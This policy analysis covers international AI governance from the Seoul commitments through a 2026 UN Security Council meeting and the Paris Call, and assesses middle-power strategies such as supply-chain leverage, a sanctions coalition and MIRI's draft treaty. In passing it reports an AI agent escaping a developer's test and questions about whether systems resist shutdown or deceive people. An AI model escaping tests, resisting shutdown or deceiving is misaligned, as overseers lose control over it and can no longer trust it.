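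Twenty companies had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. That December, *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found twelve published frameworks to assess, so a large minority of signatories seem to have missed the publication deadline by many months.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent. Almost no company set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or specified the capability level at which it would pause development. The missing pause thresholds matter particularly for the Seoul commitments, in which the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not sufficiently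 reduce. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept that promise unless it has said at what point it would stop.

These scores measure the quality of a company's framework against a demanding standard rather than compliance, so a company can score poorly even though it has published a framework.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring compliance in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wrote a detailed rubric for eight promises that companies had made to the Biden administration in 2023, then scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights (the files a thief would need), where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing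 about it would also score zero, so the study is better evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of how much companies have failed to do. It covers promises to only one government, but many of the same companies made similar promises in Seoul.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the accompanying safety document about three weeks later. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to settle the dispute, but the commitments let the parliamentarians accuse the company of breaking a specific promise, when they could otherwise have made only a general complaint about corporate secrecy.

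The incidents of summer 2026 were a harder test of the promises. Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, pointed out in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that the incidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to make their models more secure. This is a fair criticism of what the promises achieved, but it is less clear that either company broke one. The Seoul commitments mostly concern how a developer assesses risk and what it publishes, and an agent can escape from a test that the developer's own framework required.

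Governments kept the summits going, paid for the safety report and set up institutes, but they let the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds lapse.

### Institutes that lost the word "safety"

Summit texts after Seoul no longer mentioned loss of control, and the institutes' names changed soon afterwards. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after declining to sign the Paris statement, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institutes' network later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

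The American change went deeper. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre's new duties included looking for backdoors and other hidden dangers in foreign models, and resisting what the administration regards as excessive regulation by foreign governments.

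Even so, the centre kept much of its technical work. Lutnick left it in charge of voluntary agreements with developers and of national security evaluations, particularly those covering hacking and biological and chemical weapons. Its third and current name includes "Super Intelligence", in line with a presidential order that federal agencies stop writing "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026).

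Control over the centre has moved too. In October 2026 the administration was planning to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. If the plan went ahead, foreign institutes in the network would have an American partner that reports partly to the official who told the Security Council to keep out of AI governance.

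The centre's history suggests that a staffed institution survives a change of government better than a phrase does. Trump's officials dropped the vocabulary of 2023, but CNA notes that the centre has a role in their plan to test frontier models before deployment. The September signatories also wanted such testing.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

Two days after Finland and Norway launched the September Call, the UN Security Council met to discuss AI and international security. The meeting was not a result of the Call, because a French diplomatic source had already mentioned the plan on 14 September, according to Le Courrier du Vietnam's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026). France held the Council's presidency that month, and Barrot gives the summer's incidents as the reason for the meeting. Conceivably, Finland and Norway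 chose their launch date to benefit from the attention the meeting would draw.

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea held another in September 2025. ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026) reports that the 2026 meeting was the first devoted specifically to the systemic risks of the most advanced models and the possible loss of human control. One of the meeting's four guiding questions was how governments could evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them.

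The invited speakers were more specific than most governments have been. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises what they proposed:

- Yoshua Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared way to report incidents, and agreements that promote technical methods for making AI safe by design.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, a fast system for reporting and classifying incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and operators of critical infrastructure. He also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.
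- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He added common tests for loss of control, and systems that let states verify one another's commitments.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did.

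Delangue's proposal would give outsiders the most information, because a trace lets other experts look for what a company's staff missed or left out of their summary of an incident. Traces could also expose trade secrets or help attackers, so companies would probably ask for exceptions.

Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each technology it releases safe, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*. As with the Seoul frameworks, the company itself would judge what is necessary.

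The governments did not reach a common position. Kratsios argued that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" (quoted in The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*) and wanted the Council to limit itself to sharing good practice. His argument is reasonable against detailed rules but weaker against sharing incident reports, which could help governments understand the technology.

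China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation and cross-border cooperation on emergencies. He also spoke of a "quest for digital hegemony" by certain major powers, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*, and invited countries to join China's own governance initiative. Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that keeping AI under human control comes first but said that each state should decide on its own controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. A government can therefore endorse human control, the September Call's central principle, and still reject every form of international oversight.

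The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that governments could not leave protecting the public to technology companies, and Barrot wanted states to write common rules within the UN. Britain and France had stayed out of the September Call two days earlier, so agreeing with its aims was evidently not enough to make a government sign.

RMF24 reported that the meeting produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them, and Kratsios had made the American view clear. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported that the Council discussed warfare and drones when it returned to AI on 24 November. Those subjects are closer to the Council's ordinary work, and it did not visibly follow up on the control of frontier models.

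### How closely the Paris Call follows the September Call

The strongest sign of influence on a later text is in the Paris Call, which lists the September Call among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, along with the G7's Hiroshima process on AI, the Seoul commitments, the G7 meeting at Evian and the Security Council meeting. It does not mention the Bletchley Declaration or the White House Accord.

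The text credits the September Call, and some of this may be courtesy, since Finland and Norway both signed. But France, Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone also accepted the text, though they were not among the Call's launch signatories. So did Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which were not eligible to be launch signatories.

The citation doesn't show how much the drafters borrowed, so the table compares the two texts on five subjects. It also includes what the speakers told the Security Council in the time between the two texts.

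| Subject | September Call | Security Council speakers | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "must remain" under it | Altman: advanced AI should stay under it | Loss of control is a risk to evaluate |
| Outside evaluation | "Qualified evaluators" with "sufficient access" | Amodei: systems that let states assess models | "Qualified independent evaluators", where appropriate |
| Incidents | "Shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Bengio: a common definition; Altman: reporting and classification | "Align on incident classification" and share information |
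| Access to evaluation | "Countries across all regions" | Delangue: open tools, to spread capabilities | "Countries across different regions" |
| New body | "Explore creating an international institution" | Amodei: a notification system | "Exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" |

Apart from the title of the September Call, the two texts share no phrase longer than a few words. The closest matches are the references to "qualified" evaluators and to "countries across" different regions. Other wording has an older source. The Paris signatories wanted third-party evaluation to be "credible", a word ministers had used in Seoul.

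On incidents, the Paris Call is closer to what Altman and Bengio told the Council than to the September Call. The September Call's signatories asked for shared incident reports but not for a common classification. Altman later signed the Paris Call, and Bengio took part in the meeting that launched it. The obvious explanation is that the companies brought their own proposals to Paris, though the idea of joint incident monitoring goes back at least to the Seoul leaders' annex.

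Later agreements cite the September Call but adopt little of its wording, leaving out both its principle of human control and its institution.

### The proposed institution

By early December 2026, no government was known to have introduced a draft in the General Assembly on the institution that the September signatories wanted UN members to explore. The Assembly's session runs until September 2027, so this is weak evidence that the idea has failed. The 2025 resolution on the scientific panel came eleven months after leaders agreed to create the panel, even though every UN member had already accepted that goal.

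António Guterres is the proposal's most prominent supporter outside the signatories, but his term as secretary-general ends in December. In his last speech to world leaders, the day after the launch, he called for "responsible pacing" of AI, according to a statement by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign and research group. His successor will have to decide how much effort to put into a proposal that the United States dislikes.

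The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Guterres introduced at UN headquarters in September 2025 (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*), would be a natural place to discuss the institution. Its first full session was due before the Call existed, so the 2027 session in New York will be a better test of whether the signatories pursue the proposal. If it is not on the agenda there, they will have missed their most convenient opportunity to raise it.

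The G20 could provide another route. Miliband told the Security Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its 2027 G20 presidency, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He said this two days after the launch, so the Call probably did not give Britain the idea. A British proposal for the institution itself would be much better evidence of the Call's influence.

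Some critics would not count even a new UN body as success. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's appeals in *Statement* (2026) but wanted countries to act at once under their own laws. He asked for licences before companies develop and release models, criminal liability for executives, a halt to the most dangerous kinds of development, and the exclusion of companies that do not comply. No signatory is known to have introduced any of these measures because of the September Call, although ten weeks is long enough to announce a bill, if not to pass one.

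### The White House Accord and the US–China talks

The White House announced its AI arrangements with China four days after the launch of the September Call, and six companies signed the White House Accord four days after that. If the Call had prompted either, it would have achieved more than any earlier declaration on AI.

The timing makes it less likely that the Call shaped the talks between the United States and China. American and Chinese officials had met the day before the launch, and the two governments had discussed a system for notifying each other of incidents before their leaders met, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Xi's remark about human control repeated wording China had used in 2023. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent could have suggested comparing tests before release without a Finnish or Norwegian text, since his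 government was already testing models in this way.

The White House Accord came after the middle powers' statements, so they could have influenced it, but other causes explain it better. The companies' promise to prevent unintended hacking directly answered the summer's incidents, which Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reported alongside it. ABC Color noted that Amodei had proposed common safety standards for the industry earlier in September. There was also pressure from voters, with the midterm elections five weeks away. Tom's Hardware cites a poll in which 79 per cent of Americans considered AI safety more important than having frontier models.

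The contents of the Accord also suggest that the September Call had little influence on it. The Accord's controls during training and its board committees have no counterpart in the Call, and the Accord does not cover capability thresholds or shared reports between governments. No American official is known to have cited the Call in connection with the Accord. The request by twenty governments for independent evaluation may still have made the administration keener to show that it had its own answer, but only someone who took part in the preparations could confirm this.

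The Call is also unlikely to have hardened American resistance. Trump did attack a "globalist scheme" to control AI the day after the launch, but Kratsios had rejected global governance of AI in the same Security Council a year earlier, before Finland and Norway had proposed anything.

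## What could middle powers do beyond issuing statements?

Middle powers have things that frontier developers need, including chip-making machines, customers, electricity and money. Researchers and campaigners disagree about how to use this leverage. Some want a coalition to punish anyone who tries to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Others advise a closer partnership with the United States.

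### What middle powers have to bargain with

Middle powers' strongest asset is their role in the supply chain for advanced chips. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply the machines that print circuits on silicon, along with optics, wafers, materials and fast memory. The American industry depends on these supplies, according to Brookings. Taiwan has the most valuable chip industry of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues surveyed. If the Netherlands stopped ASML, its maker of lithography machines, from exporting, developers in both great powers would eventually run short of new chips. In *The Awareness Gap*, Anton Leicht lists such controls as an option for a determined middle power, but warns that they might not serve Dutch or European economic interests.

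The United States can also restrict the same supply chain, because its export rules cover some equipment that foreign companies make with American technology. The places with the most valuable positions in that chain also rely on American protection. Japan and South Korea host American troops, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan buys American weapons to deter China. Cutting off supply would also work slowly, since companies would keep the chips they already have.

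Market access is the EU's main asset. Under the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must red-team them and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Articles 91 to 93 let the European Commission demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from sale. The Commission can also impose fines.

Researchers dispute how far this influence reaches beyond Europe, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both positions. A company can sell one model everywhere and prepare the full safety documents only for European customers, so rules about paperwork may change little elsewhere. Rules that change the model itself could have wider effects, because building a separate version for each market would be expensive. The safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI are of this second kind, but the code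 binds only the companies that sign it.

Testing institutes give governments information about AI models but little power over them. Eleven of the surveyed jurisdictions have an evaluation body, but only the EU's AI Office can act on its findings. Britain's institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit, so a request from Washington could put its access in doubt.

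Data-centre sites and electricity may be easier to trade. Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said on the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' podcast that leading developers need more computing power to run models for their customers. A country could offer them a site and ask for a written guarantee that its market will get each new model on the same terms as the American market. He thinks the offer would be attractive if the country could have a gigawatt of capacity running within one to two years.

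Leicht prefers deals with companies to deals with the US government, which can reopen an agreement over an unrelated dispute. In December 2025, American negotiators brought food safety standards into talks on a technology agreement with Britain. A company with a large data centre abroad would also have a reason to lobby Washington against cutting that country off. But no existing deal guarantees that the host country won't be cut off. Leicht saw the beginnings of such a guarantee in Stargate Norway, a project that OpenAI has since partly abandoned to Microsoft.

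Middle powers are furthest behind in capital. Brookings expects five American technology companies to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on AI. In July the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large computing centres for AI, supported by up to €10 billion of public money. Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost middle powers about $500 billion over four years. He thinks a group of rich democracies could afford this but no treasury would approve it now, because the project has no clear customers and the United States could press members to stop.

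### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Governments can also regulate AI in their own countries without anyone's consent. Schwab and colleagues examined how far twenty middle-power jurisdictions had regulated general-purpose AI by the end of July 2026. The twenty include the EU, Britain, France, India, Japan, Kenya, Brazil and Taiwan.

The researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions for regional spread and for the languages their team could cover. They then checked the choice by scoring each jurisdiction on six equally weighted measures, including economic weight, defence, diplomacy and computing infrastructure. Kenya scored lowest, at 3.42, and France highest, at 8.15. The sample was not random, so its percentages can't be generalized to all middle powers.

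Five researchers read laws, official guidance, national strategies and draft bills, excluding defence and national security. They found 101 relevant documents and recorded each provision in four areas, or an absence where a completed search had found nothing. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law.

| Area | What the researchers looked for | How much of it binds |
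|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Duties to assess dangers to society or a whole sector | Four jurisdictions have binding rules; only those of the EU and South Korea reach model developers |
| Evaluation and verification | Duties to test a model or check claims about it | 6 of 136 provisions |
| Prohibitions | Bans on uses, capabilities or outcomes, and ways to detect breaches | About half of the 90 bans on uses; about a fifth of the 24 bans on capabilities |
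| Incident reporting | Duties to notify somebody after serious harm | Three provisions bind model providers, all in EU law |

The survey is inconsistent about South Korea. Its detailed findings list an article of the country's 2025 AI law as a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models, but its summary reports no such duty outside the EU.

The sample includes seven of the countries that signed the September Call at its launch: Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. They called for mandatory testing by companies, but only Germany had a binding duty on developers to test, under EU law. South Africa had no provision in any of the four areas, having withdrawn its draft AI policy in April.

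Even fewer rules address control itself. Only four provisions call for testing whether people can stop or override a system, three from the Australian state of New South Wales and one from India. The New South Wales framework, which is compulsory for the state's own agencies, includes questions about whether an AI system resists shutdown and whether it deceives people. None of the prohibitions in the sample takes effect at a defined capability threshold, and more than half do not specify who would notice a breach.

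The EU's results are strong partly because some of the survey's definitions come from the EU's own AI Act. The counts also measure how much governments have written, not how well they enforce it. Even so, the survey identifies work that governments could start at once. For example, a government outside the EU could require developers to report serious incidents to a named authority within a fixed number of days, and fine those that fail to do so.

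### A coalition to prevent superintelligence

In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI propose a much more forceful approach. Middle powers would form a coalition by treaty and impose consequences serious enough to make even a great power stop developing superintelligence. The coalition could start without either great power's agreement.

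The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20 per cent of the world's economic output and 20 per cent of its population. Until then, a government could sign without having to confront a great power with only a few allies. The rich middle powers could meet the output target, but the population target is harder. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have less than a tenth of the world's people, so the coalition would need India or many other populous countries.

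Once the treaty was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. A non-member could avoid these restrictions by accepting a verification system that checks for forbidden AI research. The proposal uses similar trade restrictions in the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons as precedents.

Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a response to each breach. The response would become harsher as the research became more dangerous:

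1. Tighter export controls.
2. Sanctions on particular targets.
3. A broad trade embargo.
4. Complete economic isolation.

In extreme cases, members would treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves. Many governments and lawyers would reject that reading of international law. Fixing the steps beforehand is meant to make the response predictable and have all members act together, so that a great power could not retaliate against one alone.

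The trade measures would also hurt members. A ban on AI services from outsiders would take American models away from members' companies, hospitals and ministries, probably before comparable replacements existed. Export controls are also hard to maintain for years. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) examines CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies controlled exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. The controls expanded over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged defection, and the Soviet Union still obtained important technologies. This coalition would also lack the American leadership that CoCom had.

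### How a club could make joining cheaper

The trade measures resemble a mechanism that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in "Climate Clubs" (2015). Every country benefits when others cut their emissions, whether or not it cuts its own, so each has a reason to leave the cuts to others. Under the proposal, a group of countries would agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside the group. An outsider would then join if the tariff cost it more than the carbon price. In his model, coalitions without a penalty achieved very little, while fairly small tariffs could sustain large coalitions if the carbon price was moderate. If the price was high, more countries preferred paying the tariff to joining.

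An example with illustrative figures shows how this could work for AI. Suppose joining the club would cost a great power $90 billion a year, because it would have to slow its AI development and admit inspectors. If it stays out, five middle powers each impose trade measures that cost it $20 billion a year. Staying out then costs $100 billion, so the great power joins. If one middle power leaves the club, staying out costs only $80 billion, and the great power no longer has a reason to join.

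| Situation (illustrative figures, $ billion a year) | Cost of staying out | Cost of joining | Great power's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 100 | 90 | Join |
| One of the five leaves | 80 | 90 | Stay out |
| Six members, and one leaves | 100 | 90 | Join |
| Four members, but the rival great power has joined | 80 | 50 | Join |

The great power could therefore afford to spend almost $10 billion a year to persuade one member to leave. If each member loses $6 billion a year in trade while the great power holds out, an offer of $8 billion would leave the defector $14 billion better off. The great power would pay $88 billion in all, still less than the cost of joining. The other four would then be paying for measures that no longer work, so they might leave too.

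A club can protect itself by having more members than it needs, as in the third row. The fourth row is based on the assumption that $40 billion of the cost of joining comes from the fear that the rival will pull ahead, and that fear would disappear once the rival had joined. Conjecture and ControlAI similarly expect each great power to eventually find it worthwhile to join, which would put more pressure on the other.

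Leicht thinks the coalition would never get that far. His *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* praises the proposal's honest account of what it would take to influence AI development from outside, but calls it an "all-in strategy" with no way to back out and large rewards for defecting. The United States could offer one government a trade deal and threaten another with the loss of military protection. Finland's withdrawal from the landmine treaty suggests that a threatened government might leave the coalition.

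One of the proposal's authors has publicly conceded that bilateral pressure is a good objection, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that defect. This could work in the example above, where a penalty of more than $14 billion would cancel the defector's gain. But such a penalty would also make governments more reluctant to join. The author's more basic reply is that leaders would have to be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that expects superintelligence to destroy its state, or to leave it permanently under American or Chinese rule, would be hard to buy off.

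Timing is another weakness, as the proposal acknowledges. A great power that believes superintelligence is a few years away and will bring total victory might accept even complete economic isolation for a time. In the example, the cost of joining would then be far above $90 billion, and no realistic tariff could match it. The proposal therefore recommends starting early, while diplomatic and economic pressure might still be enough.

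### An agreement led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction, would start with the great powers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition that the United States and China would lead through an Executive Council, which other states with particular influence over AI could join later.

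The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would not. The upper limit is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. People could keep using existing AI models, but no company could train a new one at today's frontier scale.

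To verify this, the coalition would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and check how their owners use them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, since these could produce dangerous models with less computing power.

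Middle powers would have less say in this plan than in the first, but it could not work without them. The chip supply chain that inspectors would track runs through several of them. Scher and colleagues also estimate that if the United States and China alone stopped, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years, and that developer might well be in a middle power.

The draft agreement allows enforcement against non-members as well as members. According to MIRI's *Summary*, it recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods have failed. Under *Article XII*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. Under *Article XV*, on the same site, a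 country that withdrew would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and others could still act against it. These terms make defection much harder than in an ordinary trade club, but they also give a cautious government a strong reason not to sign.

Neither great power wants the agreement, and Scher and colleagues accept this. They offer their text as a long-term goal, with a plan for reaching it in stages. They also admit that it would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They consider these drawbacks acceptable because they think even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction is too high.

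MIRI's *The Coalition* argues that rivals can cooperate, citing wartime alliances such as the one between the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. But the Soviet Union joined the Allies only after Germany had attacked it, so its leaders did not need to be persuaded of the threat. The comparison helps only if American and Chinese leaders come to see superintelligence as an equally clear danger. MIRI also argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access could be effective even if some countries never joined. This is reasonable while frontier development needs thousands of specialised chips, but better algorithms could weaken the argument.

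### Supporting the United States in exchange for guarantees

A writer at Forethought, a research organisation, starts from the opposite assumption, that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that middle powers cannot stop them. The main danger would then be that the United States becomes so rich and well armed that it no longer needs allies. It needs them now because it is competing with China and could lose, so the writer argues that middle powers should help it win while they can still ask for something in return.

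In the first stage of the plan, middle powers would secure continued access to frontier models on the same commercial terms as American companies. They could host data centres, buy shares in the developers and support American foreign policy. They would also expand their own industries, such as robots, batteries and chips, which AI will need to produce physical goods. The plan does not include building a frontier model, because catching up with the United States looks too difficult.

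Middle powers would need a way to enforce the guarantees. The writer suggests that they keep open the option of selling chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, but admits that this is currently far outside what governments would consider. A later and more extreme suggestion is to give allies a way to destroy American data centres if Washington broke its promise.

The second stage is a safeguard in case the first fails. Middle powers would demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse orders to attack them or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become far richer than everyone else, but it could not use AI to conquer its allies.

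According to the writer, the strongest objection to this second stage is that a promise of refusal would mean little if American engineers could retrain the system, switch it off or build a stronger one. A binding guarantee would therefore require the United States to give up military and political power to an AI that no later government could overrule. The guarantee would also be extremely hard to verify, and such a system would contradict the September Call's principle of human control. The writer thinks a gradual transfer of control is more realistic, with no clear moment when people lose the ability to reverse it.

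The first stage depends on a threat that few allies could credibly make. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have some of the most valuable chip assets, but they fear China and rely on American protection against it. The writer replies that attitudes may change quickly once governments understand what powerful AI means for their security, and that these governments should press their demands now because their influence will shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

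Washington may also punish countries that keep open the option of working with China. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, about Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on secure AI supply chains. Under the draft, membership is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The immediate target appears to be China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July with 29 members. Kazakhstan had joined both Pax Silica and the Chinese organization, and it also signed the September Call. It is not known whether the State Department sent the letter.

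### Shared capacity in critical uses

Brookings is concerned about a less dramatic danger, that middle powers will depend on foreign AI so completely that American or Chinese decisions control their hospitals, factories and power grids. In June 2026, for example, the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's latest models. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the order.

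One proposal, "modular sovereignty", is for countries to share the parts of AI that need scale, such as computing centres and large training runs, while each controls how it uses the results. Europe, Japan and South Korea would concentrate on robotics and industrial AI in sectors such as electricity, health care, railways and telecommunications. Hospitals and grid operators may pay more for a supplier under a legal system they trust, so middle powers would not have to compete with China on price alone.

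Brookings suggests building the first joint project around Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing AI models for robots and industry. Governments could be its customers. EU public authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, or 13.6 per cent of the EU's economic output. If governments committed part of that spending to shared projects for several years, companies could borrow against the contracts. Countries would get access in proportion to what they contributed, and lose subsidised computing and purchasing rights if they stopped contributing.

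The main objection is cost. Brookings estimates that a credible programme would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national funds could provide only tens of billions. It relies on public purchasing to narrow the gap, since governments have already budgeted for much of that spending. World trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular suppliers, so Brookings would make aggressive use of the security exceptions.

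The programme would also still depend on American technology. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which the United States could restrict. Brookings thinks Washington might respond to a middle-power coalition with conditions on chip licences, tariffs or pressure through military relationships. It recommends stockpiling chips and keeping open-weight models as a fallback. It also wants Europe and its partners to present the project as a way to strengthen supply chains. It advises them against using their position in chip-making as a weapon, and on this it disagrees with both the coalition proposal and Forethought.

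Shared capacity would do less than MIRI's agreement to prevent loss of control, because it would not limit American or Chinese developers. It could still help a government keep people in charge of AI at home. For example, a grid operator with only one supplier may have to accept a model whose developer will not let anyone test it, and a second supplier would let the operator refuse. The two plans are also hard to combine, because Noetra's cluster would far exceed MIRI's limit for unmonitored chips and its training runs would have to stay below the agreement's ceiling.

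### Leicht's case against trying to control development

Leicht's January 2026 critique of AI safety advocates applies to more than the sanctions plan. He argues that middle powers can do little to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI, and that trying has become harmful.

Leicht thinks the EU's AI Act shows the limits of regulating American companies from abroad. Governments have delayed parts of it, and a developer that finds a requirement too burdensome can ask Washington to intervene. Such rules used to work best when officials wrote them without much public attention and companies adapted before anyone organised against them, but AI is now too prominent for that. He also argues that foreign attempts to constrain American companies make AI safety look like a European cause, which weakens its supporters in the United States. Asking a middle-power government to risk its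 relations with Washington for the good of the world also makes safety advocates in that country seem indifferent to the national interest.

He wants them to work on the harms that middle powers will face whatever happens at the frontier of AI development. They could strengthen defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and help governments prepare for a future in which AI moves income from domestic workers to American companies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

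Events since January support parts of both positions. President Trump's attack on a "globalist scheme" fits Leicht's prediction that the United States will not let other countries decide what it does on AI. But OpenAI and Anthropic have since asked for international standards and signed the Paris Call, so developers do not always seek Washington's help against outside scrutiny. Leicht's strategy also depends on American goodwill. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he acknowledged that if access to frontier AI proves decisive and the United States is unreliable, the only secure option would be for middle powers to build their own frontier model.

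Schwab and colleagues offer a more limited answer to the critique, arguing that governments can close gaps in their own laws before they agree internationally on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Some of these measures would serve both sides of the argument. For example, a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents would help a country defend itself against misuse, as Leicht wants, and give it information to share under the September Call.
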